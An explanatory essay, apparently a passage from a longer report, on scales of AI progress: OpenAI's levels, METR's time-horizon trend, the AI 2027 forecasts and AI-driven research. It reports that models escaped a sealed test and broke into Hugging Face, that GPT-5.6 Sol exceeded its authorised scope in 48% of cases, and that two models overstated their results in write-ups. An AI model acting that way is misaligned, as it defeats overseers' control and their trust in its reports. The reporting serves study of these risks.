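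The goals for automated research are somewhat easier to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying he would rather define an automated researcher than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Patwardhan's figure of more than a third can at least be tracked over time, although nobody had said in advance what share would qualify a model as an intern.

### Whether the levels came in order

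By first announcement, the levels came in order. By dependability, level 4 probably came before level 3.

OpenAI's models were solving open problems by May 2026. In July the company disclosed that models in a security test had escaped from their sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the commercial product, did so 48% of the time, according to OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did. This large improvement on one test came four months after the unit-distance result. Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test, where OpenAI reported a score of 72.6%.

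Part of the reason is probably that mathematicians can check proofs and discard the wrong ones. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, and a checker rejects every wrong one, the chance of getting at least one correct proof in 300 attempts is 95% (1 − 0.99^300). But an agent that must take 100 actions in a row and gets each right 99% of the time finishes without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Real agents do better than this because they can notice and correct some of their errors, but they may notice an error only after they have sent an email or paid for tickets.

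Level 4 therefore depends on a system's best results, while level 3 depends on its usual ones. In October 2024, Weil made the related point that OpenAI often doesn't know whether a coming capability will be 90% or 99% accurate (a difference of one nine, in Karpathy's terms), and that the difference changes what products it can build.

Some parts of level 5 have also appeared early. OpenAI first gave other models a significant role in supervising training when it trained Astra, and such supervision is part of an AI company's work. But people still did a lot of the organising around the October results. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the manuscripts. OpenAI does not seem to have claimed that any system does all the work of an organisation.

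### The AGI announcement

The five levels don't include AGI, which OpenAI defines as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* whether AGI meant level 4, level 5 or a future level 6. Altman said in October 2024 that most people probably wouldn't call a level 3 system AGI, though some might.

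Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the term "AGI" at the launch of Astra, the first model the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. If he was right, OpenAI reached AGI before it reached level 5.

ARC Prize, an independent foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzle games, was more cautious. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the games' levels. The foundation called this a "step-function change" in ability but said, "we are not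 claiming that it is AGI." It noted that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

Astra's score also depended on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Testers must therefore decide which software counts as part of a system before they can judge whether the system has reached a level.

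Neither score shows whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition, which is about paid work. EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article on the two scores that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work. Altman had already met similar scepticism in July, when he said, days after the Hugging Face disclosure, that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) argued in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong.

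### An objection to the upper levels and the case for a loose scale

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, objected in 2024 that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI presented the scale as tracking progress towards human-level AI. He used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general fields. He argued that a system that makes discoveries people have not made might qualify through the quality of its intelligence, and that one that does an organisation's work would qualify by combining many smaller intelligences. He thought even level 2 might qualify, because a machine that solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate solves them much faster. He acknowledged that OpenAI might mean only systems as capable as people or their organisations.

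The objection is strongest for level 5 if the organisation is a large research laboratory, but weak if it is a grocery shop. The results of 2026 count against the objection for level 4, because AI settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades while still failing at ordinary computer tasks. Innovation in one field therefore didn't require general superintelligence.

Manheim's second objection has held up better. He argued that the five items are separate applications or outcomes, and that nobody knew what order they would come in. Many people can act independently without doctoral-level reasoning, and many organisations run well without anyone who has a doctorate. He raised the possibility of an innovator that could not work independently for several days, which is close to what OpenAI had in mid-2026.

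A loose scale can still be useful for communication. OpenAI wanted to help people understand its thinking and planned to show the levels to investors, who can follow "agents come after reasoners" more easily than a set of test scores. Altman said the company used the levels because the term "AGI" had become overloaded. Talking about agents at least tells people what kind of product to expect.

The scale's vagueness also helped OpenAI commercially. Goldman observed that being on the verge of level 2 made the company look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead. At the time, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had attained it. A scale that tied AGI to a numbered level would have given the board less control over that decision.

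## METR's time horizon as a scale with measured steps

OpenAI's five levels have no common unit, so nobody can say how far the agent level is from the innovator level. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures every system in the same unit, the time a human expert needs to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

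In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a similar idea. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI would have to beat them at quick trivia questions and at recognising objects in pictures. A 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, according to the explainer *What is the t-AGI framework?*. The explainer also describes a (t,n)-AGI, which beats n experts working together for time t. Ngo gave examples but no test, and METR made the idea measurable by restricting it to tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.

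### From timed tasks to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues began with 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on. Each of 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted each task about eight times.

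For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes and failures. If t is the length of a task and h the model's horizon, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is 50%. Only the ratio t/h matters, so the formula treats every doubling of task length alike.

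A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon implies about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks overall, but the chance on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

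Last, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises all the horizons together.

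### Newer tasks and a faster trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long, up from 14. Time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, had already noticed faster growth on the old tasks.

METR updated its chart again in November 2026, adding much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, from the news site The Information: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

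| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | About 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (109 on the old tasks) |
| METR's update, November 2026 | Recent leading models | About 110 days |

As a rough check on the last row, going from a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026, when Astra came out, takes 4.4 doublings in 17 months, or one every 3.8 months.

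Even people close to the data expected slower progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, a working week. Seven weeks later, she judged this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

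The trend is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. At 3.6 months per doubling, that moves the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about four months. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time itself, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for that.

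### Five levels measured in doublings

A time horizon has no levels, but it is easy to add some, such as an hour, a working day (8 hours), a working week (40), a working month (167) and a working year (2,000). The number of doublings in a step is log₂ of the ratio of the higher level to the lower one. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time the step takes.

| Step | Size in hours | Size in doublings | Months, at 7 per doubling | Months, at 4 per doubling |
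|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour to day | 7 | 3.0 | 21 | 12 |
| Day to week | 32 | 2.3 | 16 | 9 |
| Week to month | 127 | 2.1 | 14 | 8 |
| Month to year | 1,833 | 3.6 | 25 | 14 |

Measured in hours, each step is several times larger than the one before. Measured in doublings, the step from a week to a month is the smallest, and the step from a month to a year is the largest. These differences come from how people divide their working time, not from deliberate design, and the names of the levels don't show them.

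Going from a one-hour horizon to a one-year horizon takes 11 doublings, which is 6.4 years at the slower pace and 3.7 at the faster one. Opus 4.6 passed a horizon of one working day in February 2026 and Astra was at about a week by September, so that step took around seven months, a little less than the nine in the last column. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027 and a one-year horizon in mid-2028. If the pace fell back to seven months per doubling, the dates would be late 2027 and the end of 2029. A 2025 extrapolation by Kwa and colleagues put the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

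### Whether each doubling is equally hard

These dates depend on the assumption that the doublings are of similar difficulty. Hours measure human working time in equal units, but those units needn't correspond to equal steps in difficulty for a machine.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, they let the data determine the shape of the curve. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Their model also predicted results left out of the fitting more accurately than METR's method did.

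GPT-4's horizon, about 4 minutes, was near the start of the flat stretch, and o3's was well past the end, so some of the rapid growth between 2023 and 2025 may have come from unusually easy doublings. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Their results also give some support to the idea that doublings above 30 minutes are equally difficult, at least up to the length of the longest tasks in the set.

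Beyond that length, people disagree about whether each doubling should be easier or harder than the last. One argument for easier doublings is that long tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't. Most year-long projects break up into parts that take days or weeks, which is the explainer's reason for expecting a 1-year AGI to beat people at basically everything. A system that can plan, track and complete those parts would have little left to learn. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, bases its forecast partly on this argument.

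METR's definition of a task weakens the argument. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The scale therefore excludes tasks that split easily, and those that remain may need memory and judgement that a short task never tests.

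The opposite argument is that long tasks are usually messier, with vaguer goals and slower feedback on decisions. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth, though even the messier tasks in the set had automatic scoring.

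METR's November 2026 update included tasks whose results are hard to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics, but it is harder to use when nobody can define success or when the answer takes months to arrive. If these problems are more common in year-long tasks than in shorter ones, the later doublings of the time horizon will be harder than the early ones.

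The shorter doubling times since 2023 don't settle the dispute, because companies may have put more computing power and money into each doubling. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps accelerating until the horizon becomes infinite.

Moderate differences in difficulty have a limited effect over the next few levels. Going from a horizon of a week to one of a year takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at a constant 3.6 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 16 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is about 26. The difference becomes much larger later on. With shrinking doubling times, any number of doublings would fit within 36 months, so the horizon would pass any length within three years, while with growing doubling times, progress would keep slowing.

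### Reliability

METR also reports the horizon at 80% success, which is more relevant to people who need a reliable assistant. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. GPT-5's was 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), compared with more than two hours at 50%. The two horizons have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days in the original data. A working week is five times as long as a working day, so AI reaches a one-week horizon at 50% at about the time it reaches a one-day horizon at 80%.

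METR doesn't report horizons at 99%, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Any 99% figure therefore depends on the curve one assumes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explores a simpler curve than METR's, on which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by h, the 50% horizon, so p = 0.5^(t/h) for a task of length t. The table applies both curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, assuming that the 80% horizon on METR's curve is a fifth of that.

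| Success rate | Longest task, METR's logistic curve | Longest task, constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 35 minutes |

The observed gap of four to six times is larger than the factor of 3.1 that a constant chance of failure would produce. On either curve, a model that can sometimes do a week's work is dependable only on tasks that take well under an hour. A rule that takes effect at "one week" therefore also has to include a success rate. For dangerous uses, 50% may be too high a threshold, since an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

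### Different work and different people

In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current pace. Even within software, the rate of growth varies. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real open-source programs, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suspected the time estimates for SWE-bench's easier repairs were too short.

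A time horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. When METR used repairs to its own software as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to two to eight hours of work for someone who knows the project.

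Data from inside OpenAI is roughly consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform on its own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon at around three hours, or a thirteenth of METR's working week. Performance also varied widely between types of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

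Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a harsher conclusion from data at 80% success. He calculates that, for the same models, METR's chart implies horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times as long as those Google observed, a gap of at least five doublings, and he finds that it is growing. However, he extrapolated his benchmark figures from a different index of AI ability, and using 80% success widens the gap. Some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. If one in ten is, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which sharply shortens its horizon.

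Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the staff of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results mean that a date for "one week" on METR's scale can be a year or more too early for a week of a particular company's work, even if METR measured its tasks correctly.

### Too few long tasks

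METR now has the least data on the steps that matter most to planners. As of March 2026, none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) estimated that its choice of tasks often made results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, which is as wide as the step from a month to a year. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

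With so few long tasks, small changes have large effects. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two more successes would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies train their models on for commercial reasons. A company could therefore raise its score quickly without its models improving as much at other work.

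METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks, and the November update added some. But METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing one year-long task would take 8,000 hours of work, three times the total for all attempts in the original study. The attempts would also take a year, during which the horizon would grow tenfold at the current pace. Estimates are quicker, and METR already relied on experts' judgement for 29% of its 228 tasks, because too few people had succeeded or the times were unusable.

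*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting how long people would need for a task from how well AI models do on it, which avoids timing people on every new benchmark. This could extend the scale to much longer tasks. But the method can't show whether a doubling from six months to a year is as hard as one from one hour to two, because its predictions already assume a relationship between human time and difficulty for AI.

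## AI 2027 and its estimates of the gap between milestones

METR can measure steps only up to the length of its longest tasks. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, deals mostly with AI beyond that range. In the scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI that takes over the company's research, and superintelligence follows within a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the estimates behind this part of the scenario. Unlike most ladders, it gives each step both a size, in years of human research, and an expected calendar time.

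| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human researcher |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the company's median researcher |
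| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best human professional by twice as much as the best exceeds the median, at every cognitive task |

"Twice as much" means twice as many doublings. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), a superintelligent AI researcher's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's (four doublings).

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long it would take if people did all the research with a fixed supply of computing power. They then estimated a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves when AI systems help. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as people would make in five weeks without AI help.

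| Gap | Years with humans alone, median (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of 0 | 5 → 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 → 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 → 2,000 | 0.16 years |

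The forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The median date for superintelligence is then April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated four years for the first gap by considering what a superhuman coder might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman researcher, partly because of Moravec's paradox and the general difficulty of guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training exercises, which would take people about two years to build. They gave the remaining 60% to cases that would require much more computing power for training or a scientific advance, and allowed about five years for either.

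### From years of human work to months

Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the multiplier exponentially as research crosses a gap. In the first gap it starts at 5, reaches about 11 when half the work is done, and ends at 25. If a gap takes H years with humans alone and the multiplier rises from a to b, the calendar time in years is

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

For the first gap, T = 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 = 4 × 0.16 / 1.609 = 0.40 years, or nearly five months. The published median is lower, at 0.3 years, because it includes a 15% chance that the step takes no time. The same formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years for the other two gaps, which matches the published figures.

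AI 2027 estimates that each gap would take humans about five times as many years of research as the one before. But it also estimates that the average research speed-up rises from 10 times in the first gap to 64 in the second and about 590 in the third, so each step takes less time than the last even though it is harder. At those speeds, all three gaps, which add up to 118 years of human research, take about ten months.

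The later gaps are harder to cross because research has diminishing returns. The forecast assumes that AI ability rises by a fixed factor each time the total stock of research doubles. If that stock is 10 years of work when AI matches the company's median researcher and 15 when it matches the best one, it has grown by a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large by definition, so the stock must grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, to almost 34 years, which takes another 19 years of work. If the first step takes 10 years of work instead of 5, the next takes 60 instead of 19. This sensitivity is one reason the intervals in the table are so wide.

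The intervals would be even wider if the simulation included uncertainty about the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to add. The next table applies the formula to the median human years (4, 19 and 95) with other multipliers.

| Multipliers at the four milestones | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 25, 250, 2,000 (the forecast) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
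| Half of each | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Rise to 25, then stop | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Stay at 5 | 0.80 | 3.8 | 19 | 24 |

Doubling or halving every multiplier changes the total time by less than a year. The total depends much more on whether the multiplier keeps growing after AI matches the best human researchers. If it stops growing at that point, each step takes longer than the last.

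The evidence for that later growth is thin. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied guesses about separate benefits, such as wasting less computing power, and got a progress multiplier of 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same approach gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they thought was too high. They preferred two methods based on small surveys, which gave 26 and 24. For the next milestone, they relied on estimates from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The friends' median estimate was that if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best, it would be 3.25 times as productive as if they were all median, just from choosing better experiments. Two such jumps multiply progress by about 10, which raises the multiplier from about 25 to 250. The last multiplier, 2,000, is a rough extrapolation from these figures.

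Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who expected the steps to take longer. The forecasters' combined medians were 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second.

### Criticism of the start date

The March 2027 date comes from the scenario, and a separate model supports it. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, partly by extending METR's time horizon trend. The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the model's code and method in detail and called it "pretty bad". As *The practical value of flawed models* notes, much of the critique concerns the model's "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, regardless of how much AI contributes to research. With median settings, the model puts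 the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential.

Lifland checked titotal's draft for errors, agreed with some of the points and promised changes, though he disagreed about method. He had already revised the model after earlier feedback, which lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by 2027 but left it substantial. titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the revised version. A third blogger argued in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that most other forecasts would fare much worse under the same scrutiny. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the curve more plausible. The dispute doesn't affect the gap estimates, which start from the superhuman coder whenever it arrives.

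### Limits from computing power and experiments

A more direct objection to the multipliers is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If 10% of research time is spent on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, research can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that computing power is a serious constraint. They estimate that people working 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress only about seven times as fast. But they reply that the law assumes researchers keep running the same experiments. An AI that chose experiments ten times as valuable would make ten times the progress, even if each one took as long as before.

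AI 2027's estimate of the gap between milestones depends on how much better than people an AI can be at choosing experiments, a skill known as research taste. It estimates the room for improvement at a factor of at least 1,000, because it finds no sign that the best researchers are near a limit. That figure extrapolates well beyond the human range, and AI 2027 calls some of its reasoning about the ceiling "highly speculative".

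The disagreement can also be stated in terms of r, the number of doublings in AI ability that come from one doubling of total research effort. If r is above 1, software progress can keep speeding up without more chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an r of about 4. The economic modeller Tom Davidson had lowered his own figure from 2 to 1.2, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers at Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 once you account for experiments and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the lower figures mainly measure how much less compute new software needs to match old results, and so leave out entirely new abilities. For example, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without ever playing as well as the best programs.

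By the end of the AI 2027 scenario, research runs 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, or roughly a decade of progress every day. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* argues that the scenario needs more detail on what AI research consists of, since each activity would have to speed up or become unnecessary. Kokotajlo and Lifland list activities for the earlier milestones, but their largest multipliers come from research taste as a whole.

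### Whether the milestones are separate stages

The forecast allows the first two milestones to arrive together, although the milestone names suggest that AI masters coding first, then research, then everything else. Erdil and Barnett raised the possibility that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI will automate it after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect companies to automate research early, because companies have strong incentives to do so and easy access to the data.

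METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not use the stages. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's later model, and its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. Most of its simulations show research output between 300 and 3,000 times as large by 2035, even if AI never fully automates coding or reaches superhuman research taste. On this view, a very large change could happen without any of the milestones being met at a clear moment.

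### The later model and the new dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both the timelines model and the takeoff forecast. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had inflated the earlier speed-ups. Including the computing power that experiments need added another year, so the critics who stressed experiments were partly right. The other two years came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and from other updated estimates.

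The steps after the superhuman coder also became slower. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. Ten doublings, a factor of about 1,000, would then take 26 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 3.2 times. Progress is faster in the full model because computing power also grows, and in 38% of simulations improving taste alone still makes each doubling quicker than the last.

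The AI Futures Project now also forecasts the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its August 2026 update changed the dates only slightly, but added a method that relies less on time horizons. The method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

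Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Going from 1 to 19 on that measure takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. Starting instead from his rough lower bound for the current uplift, 1.04, which came from a METR study, the same calculation takes 8.9 doublings and ends in spring 2030, about two years later. Staff at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, though Kokotajlo suspects that they overestimate it.

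The group also graded the scenario against events and found that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 held up well, but its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 did not. This is a respectable record for such a detailed scenario, but it covers only the period before the first milestone, so none of the three gap estimates has been tested yet.

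### How far AI research is automated at the end of 2026

AI agents now write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026. The companies describe a smaller human role. Anthropic, whose safety policy has a threshold for automated research, said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Tests by outside researchers have had more mixed results.

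*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI designs experiments and learns from the results. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports back. Every model uses the same agent, so the score depends much less on coding skill. There are eight tasks, and each attempt is allowed 40 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked through the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline. A model that reaches the same score as the expert in half the computing time has a multiplier of 2.

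Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. But the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

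The tasks come with quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also searched 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found no component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

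In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested directly whether models could discover a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still did not fully solve the task. The test covered only one technique, and others may be easier to find.

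In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point conference scale, both clear rejections. These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the questions, which could have made them harsher.

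The agents completed all the engineering with almost no technical help, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their failures were in judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests and never fundamentally changed course, even when AI reviewers kept finding serious faults. They also left more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

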